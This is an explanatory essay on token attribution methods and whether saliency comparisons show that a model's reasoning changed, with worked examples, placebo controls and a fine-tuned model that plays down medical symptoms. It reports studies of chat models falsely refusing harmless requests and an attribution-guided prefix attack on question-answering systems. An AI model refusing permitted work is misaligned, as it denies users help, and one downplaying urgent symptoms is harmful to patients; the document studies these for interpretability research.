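# Token Attribution Examples as Evidence That a Model's Reasoning Has Changed

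## Token attributions and claims about changed reasoning

Token attribution methods estimate how much each input token contributed to a language model's output. Tokens are the words and pieces of words that a model takes as input and produces as output. The methods give each input token a score, and researchers usually print the text with the high-scoring tokens in color (a saliency map). They often compare maps from before and after a round of training or a change of prompt, and conclude from the difference that the model's reasoning has changed.

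Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *DBR*, use a single pair of sentences as evidence that a model's reasoning has changed. They trained BERT, a small language model, to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Models trained on this task tend to learn shortcuts, such as answering "contradiction" whenever the word "not" appears. To discourage this, Li and colleagues masked the three most influential tokens in some training examples and penalized the model if its prediction shifted. Their figure uses color to show token attributions for the pair "sweeney we are flying low" and "we are flying low to the ground". The ordinary model mislabels the pair, and most of the color is on "sweeney". When the retrained model labels it correctly, more words are colored and the shades are more even. Li and colleagues infer that the model now draws on a wider range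 of words and can "better grasp the semantic meaning of the text".

Accuracy on HANS, a test set built to catch models that use shortcuts, rose from 62.4% to 68.6%, while accuracy on ordinary test data stayed at 84.5%. It is less clear what the two colored sentences add to those figures.

Researchers have made the same kind of argument about chat models. In *Think Before Refusal*, Si, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied false refusals, in which a model turns down a harmless request, such as a question about how to kill a Python process. They trained models to write a short reflection before refusing. On five prompts they chose, they measured the influence of words like "kill" by swapping in neutral words like "love". The sensitive words influenced the refusal less than they did after training without reflections, and the researchers concluded that the model relied less on them. *EVOREFUSE*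 (2025) keeps the model fixed and changes the prompt. When a harmless request contains "dangerous" and "explode", those words get the highest attribution scores and Llama 3.1 8B refuses. When neutral words replace them, "recipe" and "cake" score highest and the model answers. The paper attributes the refusals to shortcut learning.

### Computing the scores

An attribution explains a target, which can be an output token, a response or a difference between scores. In the "sweeney" figure, both rows give the correct label as the target, although the ordinary model chose a different label. If those target labels are accurate, the color on "sweeney" shows that the word raised the score of the correct label, not that it led the model to the wrong one. A contrastive target avoids this problem. *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?* (Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues,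 2024) attributes the probability of the correct token minus the probability of a specific wrong one, so a high score means the input token favored the correct token over the wrong one.

Write $F(x)$ for the target output on a prompt $x$ with tokens $x_1, \dots, x_n$. Inside the model each token is a list of numbers, its embedding, so a researcher can shrink a token or set it to zero as well as delete it. The simplest method, erasure, removes one token and records the change:

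$$a_i = F(x) - F(x_{\setminus i})$$

Here $x_{\setminus i}$ is the prompt without token $i$. Some researchers remove the token by deleting it, some zero its embedding, and Ye and colleagues block the model's access to it in every layer, which leaves the other tokens in place. With any of these methods, the altered prompt may be unlike anything in the training data. Bastings and Filippova (2020) point out in *The elephant in the interpretability room* that a drop in the output may then reflect how unusual the input is, not how important the missing token was.

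Gradient times input avoids removal. The gradient $\nabla_{x_i} F(x)$ is the rate at which the output changes as the embedding of token $i$ changes slightly, and the method multiplies it by the embedding itself:

$$a_i = \nabla_{x_i} F(x) \cdot x_i$$

Bastings and Filippova call the gradient alone a measure of sensitivity and the product of the gradient and the input embedding a measure of saliency. A model can be highly sensitive to changes at a position even if the word there contributes little to the output. The product is a linear estimate of how the output would change if the token's embedding were shrunk to zero, and it is accurate only if the output changes linearly as the embedding shrinks.

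Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced, replaces the guess with a sum along a path. The path starts at a baseline $x'$, an input that stands for "no information", and runs straight to the real input:

$$a_i = (x_i - x'_i) \cdot \int_0^1 \nabla_{x_i} F\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)\, d\alpha$$

For text, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline of all-zero embeddings. They concede that this is not a valid text, and defend it on the ground that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings. The scores have a convenient property, which they call completeness:

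$$\sum_{i=1}^n a_i = F(x) - F(x')$$

Completeness means that the attributions add up to the difference between the output on the prompt and the output on the baseline. In practice a program approximates the integral with 20 to 300 steps, and completeness is a check on whether it used enough. Later processing can break this property. To find shortcuts, for example, Li and colleagues rank tokens by the length of their attribution vectors. This discards the sign, so a word that counted against the label looks the same as one that counted for it.

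The baseline also determines which part of the input's influence the scores measure. In *Did the Model Understand the Question?*, Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues (2018) studied a system that answers questions about images. Their baseline kept the image but emptied the question, so that the scores would measure only the influence of the question's words. They excluded every case in which the system gave the same answer to the empty question, because the scores are uninformative there.

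### When either of two words is enough

The methods can disagree completely on a model simple enough to work out by hand. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, use a tiny network of this kind. Suppose a prompt contains two words, either of which is enough for the answer. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ equal 1 when the word is present and 0 when it is absent, and let

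$$F(x_1, x_2) = \min(1,\; x_1 + x_2).$$

Both words are present, so the output is 1. Erasing either word alone doesn't change the output, since $F(0,1) = F(1,0) = 1$, so erasure gives both words a score of 0. The gradient at $(1,1)$ is also 0, because the sum is already 2 and a slight change in either word leaves the output at its maximum. Gradient times input therefore also gives both words 0. Neither method highlights anything in the prompt, although the output depends entirely on these two words.

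With a baseline of zero, the path for integrated gradients runs through the points $(\alpha, \alpha)$, where the output is $\min(1, 2\alpha)$. The gradient for each word is 1 up to $\alpha = 0.5$ and 0 after that. The integral is therefore 0.5 for each word, and the two scores add up to 1, as completeness requires.

All of these numbers are correct, but they measure different things. Erasure measures the effect of removing one word while the other remains, gradient times input extrapolates from tiny changes at the real prompt, and integrated gradients divides up the whole rise from an empty prompt to the full one. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) argues that the question of which method is "correct" is usually ill-posed, because each defines importance under its own assumptions.

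Suppose further training changes the rule so that the model gives the answer only when both words are present: $G(x_1, x_2) = \max(0,\; x_1 + x_2 - 1)$. The output on this prompt is still 1. Erasing either word now reduces it to 0, and the gradient for each word at $(1,1)$ is 1. Along the path from the baseline, the gradient for each word is 0 up to the halfway point and 1 after it, which again integrates to 0.5.

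| Method | Either word is enough | Both words are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Erasure | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Gradient times input | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

The model's logic has clearly changed, from "or" to "and", yet the integrated-gradients maps before and after are identical. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge this limit, writing that their method does not address interactions between inputs or the logic the network uses.

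### Attention weights are something else

Li and colleagues describe the color on "sweeney" as a strong "attention weight", but they computed it with integrated gradients, which produce a different quantity. In each layer, a language model updates its representation of a position by taking a weighted average of vectors from other positions. Attention weights are the weights in that average, so they describe one operation in one layer. Bastings and Filippova note that by the later layers, the vector at a word's position may already contain information from many other words. An attribution, by contrast, covers the whole path from the input to the target output.

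Even within a single layer the weight is only part of the matter. Cunningham and Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, write the contribution of token $j$ to the layer's output $o_i$ at position $i$ as a product of three factors:

$$c_{ij} = \alpha_{ij} \cdot \frac{\lVert \tilde v_j \rVert}{\lVert o_i \rVert} \cdot \cos(o_i, \tilde v_j)$$

Here $\alpha_{ij}$ is the attention weight, $\tilde v_j$ is the vector that token $j$ supplies to the average, and the cosine measures how closely that vector's direction matches the output's. A token with a large weight but a tiny vector, as is often the case for the first token of a text, contributes almost nothing. Cunningham and Cirone tested four measures on four models of about 7 to 8 billion parameters by removing the tokens that each measure ranked highest or lowest and recording how much the models' predictions worsened. Raw attention weights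 were the worst at identifying the important tokens.

*RL Teaches VLMs Where to Attend but Not How to Perceive* (2026) tracks a model that handles both images and text during reinforcement learning (training with rewards). Over successive checkpoints (saved versions of the model), image tokens receive a growing share of attention in the deep layers. The paper calls this "clear mechanistic evidence" that the model has become less biased toward text. The shift in attention is real, but a larger share of attention doesn't necessarily mean a larger effect. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) reports that in several other models of this type, certain image tokens take 29% to 77% of the attention within the image but supply only 3% to 16% of the size of the attention output. Removing their contribution hardly changes the output's direction. In some layers of Gemma 4, however,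 removing the corresponding tokens changes the direction considerably, so the effect has to be measured in each model.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation's faithfulness is easy to confuse with its plausibility. Faithfulness is how well the explanation reflects what the model computes, while plausibility is how convincing it looks to people, whether or not it is faithful. Bastings and Filippova argue that developers should care mainly about faithfulness, since a model may not work the way a human would expect.

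Mudrakarta and colleagues give an example of attributions that look implausible but are supported by a test. Their system correctly answered "very" to the question "how symmetrical are the white bricks on either side of the building". Integrated gradients put the weight on a few words such as "how" and "bricks", and little on "symmetrical". No sensible reader would answer the question that way, but when the researchers replaced "symmetrical" with "spherical", the system still answered "very", as the scores implied. In the "sweeney" figure, by contrast, the evenly spread color looks like careful reading, but Li and colleagues report no test on that pair to support this interpretation. The obvious test would be to delete "sweeney" and see whether either model changes its label.

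Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) define faithfulness by two conditions in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. The scores must predict, within a stated tolerance, what happens when someone intervenes on the model or its input. Training must also have prepared the model for that kind of intervention, since otherwise the result is little evidence of how the model normally operates. Ordinary attributions often fail one of these conditions. A gradient describes the effect of a tiny change, when the researcher wants to know the effect of removing a word. Using a zero embedding gives most language models an input that never occurred in their training.

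### What "the reasoning changed" can mean

In its weakest sense, the claim that a model's reasoning has changed means that its output now depends on different parts of the input. Si and colleagues make this kind of claim when they say that the model relies less on "kill". Attributions are at least meant to measure this dependence, and anyone can check the claim by changing words in the input and seeing how the output changes.

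A stronger reading of the claim is that the model's internal computation has changed. Two models can depend on the same words in the same way and still compute the output differently. Integrated gradients cannot reveal this difference, because Sundararajan and colleagues designed the method to satisfy implementation invariance, which requires that two networks that give the same output on every input receive the same attributions, even if their internal computations differ. This property is useful for explaining input-output behavior, but it means the method cannot detect a purely internal change. Detecting such a change requires measurements inside the network. *What Changed?* (2022) compares language models before and after training meant to reduce gender bias, using causal mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through a given component. The neurons whose behavior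 changed most were in the first two layers.

Finally, the phrase can refer to the reasoning that the model writes down. Si and colleagues trained their models to write such reasoning. When asked how to kill a Python process, their version of Llama 2 7B trained without reflections refused, citing illegal or harmful activities. The version trained with reflections first stated that the question concerned a programming operation, then answered it. The text plainly changed, but such text (a chain of thought) may not reflect the computation behind the answer. Madsen and colleagues stress that ordinary training does nothing to ensure that it does.

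A change in one of these respects does not imply a change in the others. In the two-word example, the dependence on the input changed from "or" to "and", but the model's written output stayed the same. A paper that shows highlighted words and uses the word "reasoning" has usually measured something close to the first meaning, leaving readers to assume one of the others.

### From the model to the claim

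The claim that a trained model "now grasps the meaning" depends on five steps: computing attribution scores, comparing two sets of them, selecting examples, interpreting the colors, and drawing an inference from them. Any of these steps can fail even if the others are sound.

The score supports the claim only if the chosen method, target and baseline capture the kind of importance that the claim is about. Sarpong and Commey report that Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between two explanations of the same prediction, where 1 would mean the same ordering of features. Ye and colleagues tested attributions on six language models, using prompts in which most of the worked examples fit two rules and only one example showed which rule was right. Erasure was generally best at finding that example, as expected when the task cannot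 be solved without it. Plain gradient size often beat integrated gradients, and no method performed consistently across tasks and models. Some scores may not depend on what the model learned. Randomization tests check for this by scrambling the model's weights or training labels.

Comparing colors across attribution maps requires a common scale. *Rethinking Latent Visual Reasoning* (2026) sets maps from two models side by side but normalizes color intensity separately in each panel, and Mudrakarta and colleagues scale colors to the largest score in each question. This doesn't affect comparisons within one map, but between two maps a word can turn paler with its score unchanged because another word's score has grown. Changing the prompt also makes maps harder to compare. In *EVOREFUSE*, the word "dangerous" could not have scored highest in the second prompt because that prompt no longer contained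 it.

Using selected examples as evidence assumes that they are typical. Li and colleagues show one sentence pair for a task whose two development sets contain nearly 20,000 pairs. *Assessing Representation Semantics Under Language Pretraining in Fine-Grained Classification* (2026) handles this better. It compares image classifiers trained in two ways, presents its saliency maps as a complement to statistical results, and describes the visible differences as subtle. It also warns that saliency methods are not causal.

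Using colored text as evidence assumes that readers conclude from the colors only what the attribution scores support. But a reader may move without noticing from "more words are green", which describes the picture, to "the model pays attention to more words", which interprets it.

Inferring changed reasoning from changed scores assumes that the change has only one good explanation, and this assumption is the weakest part of the "sweeney" case. The two sentences share the words "we are flying low". A model that understood the sentences might well spread its scores over those words, but so might a model that only counted shared words, a known shortcut on this task. The attribution colors cannot distinguish between these models, but testing on HANS can, at least partly, because it was designed to expose models that rely on word overlap.

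## Comparing attributions before and after a change

A saliency map of a retrained model shows which words influence its output now, but not whether retraining changed their influence. In *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change*, Ciaperoni, Di Vece and colleagues (2026) trained a small chat model on bad medical advice and computed attributions for a prompt about symptoms. The word "headache" scored highest, but it may have scored highest in the original model too. When they ran the same calculation on the original model and subtracted its scores, the word whose score had increased most was "mild".

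Hemmat and Fatemi (2025), in *Delta-Audit*, call this difference a delta attribution. If $a_i^A$ is the score of token $i$ in the original model and $a_i^B$ is its score in the changed model, then

$$\Delta a_i = a_i^B - a_i^A$$

A positive delta means the token now contributes more to the target output. With erasure, for example, a delta of 2 means that removing the token lowers the target score by 2 more in the changed model than in the original.

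For erasure, gradient times input and integrated gradients, subtracting two models' scores gives the same result as attributing the difference between their outputs, $F_B(x) - F_A(x)$. For the two gradient methods, this holds only if training did not change the token embeddings, so that both models receive the same input vectors. The equivalence no longer holds if a researcher takes absolute values before subtracting. A token whose score goes from −3 to 3 has a delta of 6, but subtracting the absolute values gives 0.

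For integrated gradients, completeness also determines what the deltas add up to:

$$\sum_i \Delta a_i = \big[F_B(x) - F_A(x)\big] - \big[F_B(x') - F_A(x')\big]$$

The total change in attribution across tokens is the change in output on the prompt minus the change in output on the baseline. If training makes a model more likely to give some answer whatever the prompt, that part of the change cancels out, so it doesn't appear in any token's attribution.

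Hemmat and Fatemi use a similar sum as a check. They compared 45 pairs of small classifiers, trained on tables of measurements and images of digits, and recorded the gap between the sum of the deltas and the change in output. In five pairs the change was cosmetic, such as a different search algorithm for finding the same nearest neighbors. For these pairs the gap was zero, and the ten most important features were the same before and after. For random forests, which combine many decision trees, the deltas on one input had an average total size of 36, and the average gap was 30. Larger deltas tended to accompany larger changes in output, but their sum didn't match the change. Hemmat and Fatemi used a form of erasure, which lacks completeness, so they treat a large gap as a warning that single-feature scores may be unreliable.

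### What to hold fixed

A delta measures the change in the model only if nothing else differs between the two calculations. The prompt is easy to hold fixed when only the model has changed. When the prompt itself changes, as in *EVOREFUSE*, deltas can be calculated only for tokens that appear in both versions.

The target output is harder to choose. Two models usually write different responses, and it seems natural to compute each model's attributions for its own response. Suppose a model chooses between the answers "rest" and "doctor" by adding a constant for each answer to the contributions of two words in the prompt. Training raises the constant for "rest" by 2 and changes nothing else.

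| | Score for "rest" | Score for "doctor" |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution of "mild" | 1 | −2 |
| Contribution of "headache" | 2 | 1 |
| Constant before training | 0 | 5 |
| Total before training | 3 | 4 |
| Constant after training | 2 | 5 |
| Total after training | 5 | 4 |

The original model answers "doctor" and the retrained model answers "rest". If a researcher scores the words for each model's own answer, the score of "mild" rises from −2 to 1 and the score of "headache" rises from 1 to 2. "Headache" now has the highest score and "mild" has the largest increase, which is the pattern that Ciaperoni and colleagues report. But neither word's effect on either answer has changed. If the researcher scores both models on the same answer, whether "doctor" or "rest", each word's score stays the same.

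Comparing attributions for different responses can produce deltas even when the model has not changed. A chat model that samples its words at random will often give two different answers to the same prompt, and subtracting the attributions for one answer from those for the other yields nonzero deltas. Response length also affects the deltas, because scores summed over a long response tend to be larger than scores summed over a short one.

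Hemmat and Fatemi avoid this by choosing one class, the one that the new model predicts, and explaining both models' scores for it. With language models, a researcher can store one response $y$ and measure how probable each model finds it:

$$F(x) = \sum_t \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $y_t$ is a token of the stored response and $y_{<t}$ is the response tokens before it, so both models receive the same text at every step. *DeltaTrace* (2026) scores a stored response this way to compare a full prompt with a masked one in a single model. A response from one model may be very improbable under the other, so the calculation is worth repeating with each model's response.

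Where the answer depends on a single token, a contrastive target is simpler. In the example, the score for "rest" minus the score for "doctor" rises from −1 to 1, while the contributions of "mild" (3) and "headache" (1) stay the same. With neither word present, the difference rises from −5 to −3. The baseline therefore changes by the same amount as the output, and the deltas add up to zero, as the formula requires. A contrast is also more reliable than the raw score of one token (its logit), because adding the same amount to every token's logit changes neither the contrast nor the probabilities. Two models can therefore behave identically and still differ in their logits.

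The baseline for integrated gradients must also be the same before and after the change. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) describes four choices for text: zeros, the embedding of a mask token, the embedding of a padding token, and the average embedding. It warns that only an appropriate choice gives reliable scores. Madsen and colleagues object to both zeros and padding because ordinary chat models never learned to treat either as missing information. In an example in *Jacobian Scopes* (2026), integrated gradients from a zero baseline attributed far too much influence to the earliest tokens and obscured the decisive word, "Columbia".

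Using the same baseline for both models doesn't guarantee that such distortions cancel, because training can change how a model responds to a meaningless input. Hemmat and Fatemi therefore check whether their deltas hold up under a different baseline. Approximation error also matters more for a delta than for a single score. If two scores of about 10 are each off by 0.5, their difference can be off by 1, which may be more than the real change. *Real Images, Worse Judgments* (2026) approximates the integral with 8 steps, well below the usual 20 to 300.

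The prompt template can also affect the comparison. Chat software wraps the user's text in markers that show who is speaking, and often adds standing instructions. A base model, which has had no chat training, may get the bare text instead. Template tokens then receive some of the attribution in only one model, so the difference between the two models' attributions mixes the effect of the template with the effect of training. *Real Images, Worse Judgments* uses a baseline that keeps the template and replaces only the user's text and the image. When integrated gradients starts from the embeddings, a token that is identical in the prompt and the baseline scores exactly zero, so this kind of baseline confines the scores to the user's words. Giving both models the same template makes the comparison cleaner, but the base model may never have seen that template, so it makes sense to test both models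 with and without it.

Tokenization rarely differs between a model and its retrained copy, but it does between model families. *Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain* (2025) uses the next word of a story as its target, or the word's first token if it has several. In Llama 2 and Phi-2, that first token was sometimes an empty string, which the tokenizer produced from the space before the word, so the researchers used the second token instead. Without this correction, the target would have been part of a word in one model and an empty string in another.

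Models may also split the same input word into different numbers of tokens. Adding up the token scores preserves the word's total contribution. Bogaert, de Marneffe and colleagues (2024), in *Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models*, average the scores instead. That is harmless when every model uses the same tokenizer, as theirs did, but with different tokenizers it makes a word look less important in the model that splits it into more tokens.

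### Scaling the scores

Scaling each map to its own largest score can even reverse which tokens appear to have changed. If the raw scores of three tokens go from (4, 2, 1) to (2, 2, 1), only the first token's score has changed. But the scaled scores go from (1, 0.5, 0.25) to (1, 1, 0.5), so the first token's score appears unchanged and the other two appear to have doubled.

| Token | Raw score | Divided by the maximum | Share of the total |
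|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 → 2 | 1.00 → 1.00 | 0.57 → 0.40 |
| Second | 2 → 2 | 0.50 → 1.00 | 0.29 → 0.40 |
| Third | 1 → 1 | 0.25 → 0.50 | 0.14 → 0.20 |

After retraining, the second token's score divided by the maximum rises from 0.5 to 1.0, although its raw score is unchanged. Only the first token's raw score changed, but its normalized score stays at 1.0 and its color stays the same. A reader comparing the two maps would conclude that the model now uses the second and third tokens more, when it actually uses the first token less. The retrained model's map would also look more evenly colored, which Li and colleagues took as a sign of better understanding in the "sweeney" example.

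*Real Images, Worse Judgments* takes absolute values and reports each token's share of the total. These shares at least show the first token falling, but they also show the other two rising, because shares always add up to 1.

Raw scores can also mislead. If training only doubles the difference between a model's scores for two answers, every contrastive attribution doubles too. The raw deltas are then large for every important token, even though the tokens' relative importance hasn't changed. Hemmat and Fatemi treat this scaling as a separate kind of change and compare the models' normalized scores to look for redistribution among features. The safest presentation shows both models' raw scores on one color scale, with each token's share beside its score as a number.

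### Differences between training runs

Even a well-matched comparison picks up differences unrelated to what the model learned from the training data. A starting number called the seed determines random choices in training, such as the order of the examples. Bogaert and colleagues fine-tuned (further trained) a French language model to separate news from opinion in articles by a Belgian broadcaster. Copies trained on the same data with different seeds were about equally accurate, but their token attributions varied. Bogaert and colleagues argue that researchers should therefore describe the distribution of explanations across seeds instead of relying on a single model.

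Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026), in *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, measured this variation with 200 copies per setting. They kept only copies whose accuracy did not differ significantly, and only texts that all of those copies classified the same way. They defined stability as the average correlation between one copy's scores and the mean scores of the others. In an artificial task where one class of sentences contained "John" and the other "James", stability was close to its maximum of 1. When they replaced "James" with random words, so that only the absence of "John" marked the second class, stability for that class dropped to about 0.7. An attribution map cannot highlight a missing word, and the copies spread their scores over the remaining words somewhat differently. Stability also differed significantly between two realistic tasks, classifying scientific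 abstracts and classifying news articles.

These experiments used a different attribution method, which passes the output score back through the network layer by layer, so the exact figures don't carry over to integrated gradients. But they do show why a before-and-after delta should be compared with the chance differences between training runs. If two copies trained on identical data differ by 0.3 on a token, a delta of 0.3 on that token is not evidence that the new data mattered. Retraining with several seeds shows how large these chance differences are. A placebo model, which is a copy trained in the same way on data that should not cause the change, shows which differences almost any further training would produce.

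### An experiment with bad medical advice

Ciaperoni and colleagues used both controls, though not at every step. Their main model was a very small version of Qwen2.5, with half a billion parameters. After they fine-tuned it on bad medical advice, it played down symptoms and discouraged people from acting promptly. They gave the original and fine-tuned models 93 descriptions of urgent medical situations and searched the responses for set phrases that recommend urgent care. The share of responses containing such a phrase fell from 29.0% (27 responses) to 10.8% (10 responses), a drop of 18.3 percentage points with a confidence interval from 8.6 to 29.0. Three copies trained with different seeds all ended between 8.6% and 10.8%.

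The placebo was another copy of the model, trained on correct medical advice. It recommended urgent care in 36.6% of the situations, 7.5 points more than the original model, a difference small enough to be chance (interval −4.3 to 18.3). Fine-tuning on medical text does not in itself make this model less cautious. But training on correct advice may make a model recommend urgent care more often, so the 25.8-point gap between the placebo and the model trained on bad advice may include some effect of the correct advice.

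To locate the change, they compared the two models' internal states layer by layer. The states were similar in the early layers and differed most at layer 22 of 24. They then used activation patching, which replaces part of a model's internal state with the state from another run or model. As the retrained model wrote each token, they replaced its state at layer 22 with the original model's. This raised the urgent-care rate from 10.8% to 22.6%, an increase of 11.8 points (interval 2.2 to 20.4), which is nearly two-thirds of what the model had lost. Patching layer 3 instead gave a rate of 7.5%, and patching layer 22 of the placebo model did not raise its rate. Patching in the opposite direction lowered the original model's rate from 29.0% to 10.8%.

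This is good evidence that the state at layer 22 carries much of the difference in behavior, but weaker evidence about where the difference arises. Ciaperoni and colleagues note that patching the last layer trivially reproduces the original model's output, and layer 22 is only two layers before the end. This doubt applies less to their results for Llama 3.1 8B, where they patched layer 13 of 32 and another language model rated the patched answers almost as safe as the original model's.

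The attribution result is much narrower. They used integrated gradients with a baseline of zero embeddings, combined the scores over the response tokens, and showed the changes in score for a single prompt. The scores for "headache" and "mild" both rose. "Mild" rose more, and they called its increase "the most diagnostic signal of the shift". It was the largest increase in all three training runs.

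The three runs with different seeds make it unlikely that "mild" came first because of a random feature of one run. They don't show that the retrained model generally gives more weight to words that play down symptoms, because each run used the same sentence. For the comparison of layers, Ciaperoni and colleagues went from 15 prompts to 50, added paraphrases, and found almost the same pattern. They report no such test for the attributions. That test would need prompts with "slight", "severe" or no such word.

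### Ten requirements for explaining a change

Ciaperoni and colleagues also propose ten requirements for explanations of a change in a model. For comparability, researchers should measure both models under the same conditions, locate the change in particular parts of the network, and identify differences that accompany the change in behavior. To be valid, the explanation should hold under paraphrasing and retraining, and it should be specific to the training being studied. It should also make a testable causal claim and suggest a way to correct the behavior. The last three requirements are that it show when in training the change began, link its claims to the data and settings behind them, and separate correlations from causal findings.

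It is doubtful that the "mild" result meets the requirement for shared conditions, though they think it meets that one as well as those for relevance to the behavior and robustness. Their appendix calls for matched targets, but for the experiment they describe attributing the response tokens that each model generated, and their formula for the delta includes the prompt but no response. They do not state that they scored both models on the same text. If they explained each model on its own response, the "rest" and "doctor" example applies directly, and a general push toward advising rest, unrelated to any word in the prompt, could have made "mild" gain the most.

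Ciaperoni and colleagues report the placebo model's urgent-care rate and its response to patching, but not its attributions, so the attribution to "mild" might have risen just as much in a model trained on correct advice. One of their own experiments, on Llama 3.1 8B, shows how misleading a comparison without a placebo can be. When they added the words "but it's probably something serious" to the urgent situations, the original model recommended urgent care significantly more often. The rate for the model trained on bad advice rose only from 2.2% to 3.2%, and a placebo trained on creative writing showed no significant response either. Without the placebo, it would have looked as if the bad advice had made the model insensitive to the warning. The effect of the added words differed between the two retrained models by only 3.2 points (interval −12.9 to 7.5). The researchers conclude that the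 lost sensitivity is not specific to the medical training, although the interval is wide enough to allow a moderate difference.

They write that simple differences between attributions "remain primarily correlational" and do not establish the mechanism behind a change.

They also answer three objections to the approach. The first is that behavioral tests are enough. They reply that such tests show what changed and when, but can't be used to predict further changes or guide a correction. The second is that methods for explaining a single model are enough. They reply that without the original model, nobody can tell an old pattern from a new one, as with "headache". The third is that researchers already compare models. They reply that without common criteria, two comparisons can look equally plausible and still be incompatible.

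The objection about behavioral tests is somewhat valid for the token attributions in this experiment. The fall in urgent-care recommendations was clear without them, and the patching that partly reversed it did not depend on them. The "mild" result is more useful as a hypothesis, and it is easy to test. A researcher could replace "mild" with "severe" in many prompts and check whether the urgent-care rate changes more in the retrained model than in the original and the placebo.

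## What one example can show, and how choosing examples misleads

Suppose a researcher replaces "mild" with "severe" in the headache prompt, and the retrained model's advice changes while the original model's does not. That one example would prove that training changed the effect of this word on at least one prompt. But it would be almost no evidence that the retrained model generally gives more weight to words that play down symptoms, because that claim also covers prompts nobody has tried.

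One example can still expose a bug, suggest a hypothesis or refute a claim that something never happens. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) regard proof that a phenomenon exists as a weak result in most cases, but a stronger one when there was strong evidence against its existence. One counterexample matters a great deal if a developer has good grounds for saying that a medical model ignores the patient's name, whereas another example of the model reacting to "mild" adds little if everyone already assumes that it sometimes does.

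An attribution score alone doesn't prove even an existence claim, because different methods can disagree about the same prompt. Proving one requires changing the input and checking the output. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) ran each question 100 times, then removed one token and ran it another 100 times. On one question, removing "hard" from "hard-working" cut the model's accuracy from 100% to about 0%. The repeated runs matter because a model that samples its words can change its answer by chance.

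That result refutes any claim that the model ignores incidental wording. But it is weak evidence about which tokens will matter on another question, because the researchers found that the influential tokens varied a great deal, even among questions of the same type. On one question that the model usually got wrong, removing any one of many tokens raised accuracy to nearly 100%.

### Question-answering systems that ignored the question

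In 2018, Mudrakarta and colleagues started with odd-looking examples and went on to measure failures. They studied three systems that answered questions about images, tables and passages of text. In the image system, words such as "there", "what", "how" and "doing" tended to get the highest scores, while informative nouns often scored very low. The system still answered "very" when the "white bricks" question was changed to the nonsensical "how fast are the bricks speaking on either side of the building".

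They then measured how common this was. They replaced the subject of each question with a noun that consistently had low attribution scores, such as "copyrights" or "childhood". The system gave the same answer to 75.6% of the questions it had originally answered correctly. In another test, they deleted every word except "color" from every question, and the system kept more than half of its original accuracy. Most of that came from the images, since the system kept 44.3% of its original accuracy when the questions were empty.

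The researchers used the high-scoring words to design an attack. They combined these words into phrases that add nothing to a question, and put each phrase in front of every question. For comparison, they did the same with phrases made of low-scoring words.

| Words added before the question | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 61.1% |
| "what is the answer to" | 31.7% |
| "in not many words" | 32.5% |
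| "in not a lot of words" | 35.5% |
| Any of these three | 19.0% |
| "tell me" (control) | 51.3% |
| "answer this" (control) | 55.7% |
| "answer this for me" (control) | 49.8% |
| Any of the three controls | 46.9% |

In the "any" rows, a question counts as wrong if at least one of the three phrases makes the system fail. The control phrases also reduce accuracy, so part of the drop comes from simply adding words. But accuracy is 17 points lower with "in not many words" than with "answer this for me", though both are four words long, so the attributions had identified words that influenced the system.

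The table system turned each question into a series of operations on the table. For "which nation earned the most gold medals?", one operation it chose was "first", which picks the top row, and the attributions traced this choice to the word "gold". The answer was right only because the table listed the countries in order of rank. The system's accuracy fell from 33.5% to 23% on altered tables. Four empty phrases built from words with high attribution scores reduced accuracy to 3.3%, while control phrases left it at 27.1%.

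Earlier research had found that adding a misleading sentence to a passage could fool systems like the third one. Mudrakarta and colleagues used attributions to predict which of these attacks would work. After studying 100 of them, they suspected that an attack tends to fail when the added sentence omits a noun or adjective from the question that has a high attribution score. Across 1,000 attacks, 63% of those that omitted such a word failed, compared with 40% of the rest. The rule describes a real tendency but has many exceptions, so anyone could find dozens of examples that seem to prove or refute it.

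### Shortcuts in newer models

These three systems are long obsolete, but researchers still use attributions to look for shortcuts. Chen and Besenk (2026), in *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models*, automated the search. They trained small language models to classify film reviews, news articles and software issues. In each test, attribution is used to find an influential word, and another language model replaces it with a weaker one, such as "good" for "superb". Automatic checks discard rewrites that change the meaning or read unnaturally. The researchers count a failure if the classifier gives a remaining rewrite a different label from the original.

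This search found 2.3 times as many verified failures as simple editing rules did, and it showed that the models relied too heavily on names and formatting. Human annotators agreed that most of the accepted rewrites preserved the correct label. But some tests of this kind are unfair. Chen and Besenk also insert distracting words, and one of their illustrations turns "It provides a fresh perspective" into "It provides a fresh, albeit terrible, perspective". The added words change the sentiment, so it would be reasonable for a classifier to switch from positive to negative.

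*Auditing Tool Traces in Agentic LLMs* (2026) gives clearer evidence of a shortcut. A language model fine-tuned on a task about immune receptors saw prompts that included the catalog codes of protein structures. An initial analysis showed that the codes helped predict the correct label, but it didn't show whether the model used them. When the researchers removed the codes from the prompts without retraining the model, its score for ranking cases fell from 0.81 to 0.50, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When they removed the peptide sequences instead, the score was 0.82. The initial analysis had also singled out the first few characters of the codes, but the test removed whole codes, so the researchers claim only that the model depends on the codes as a whole.

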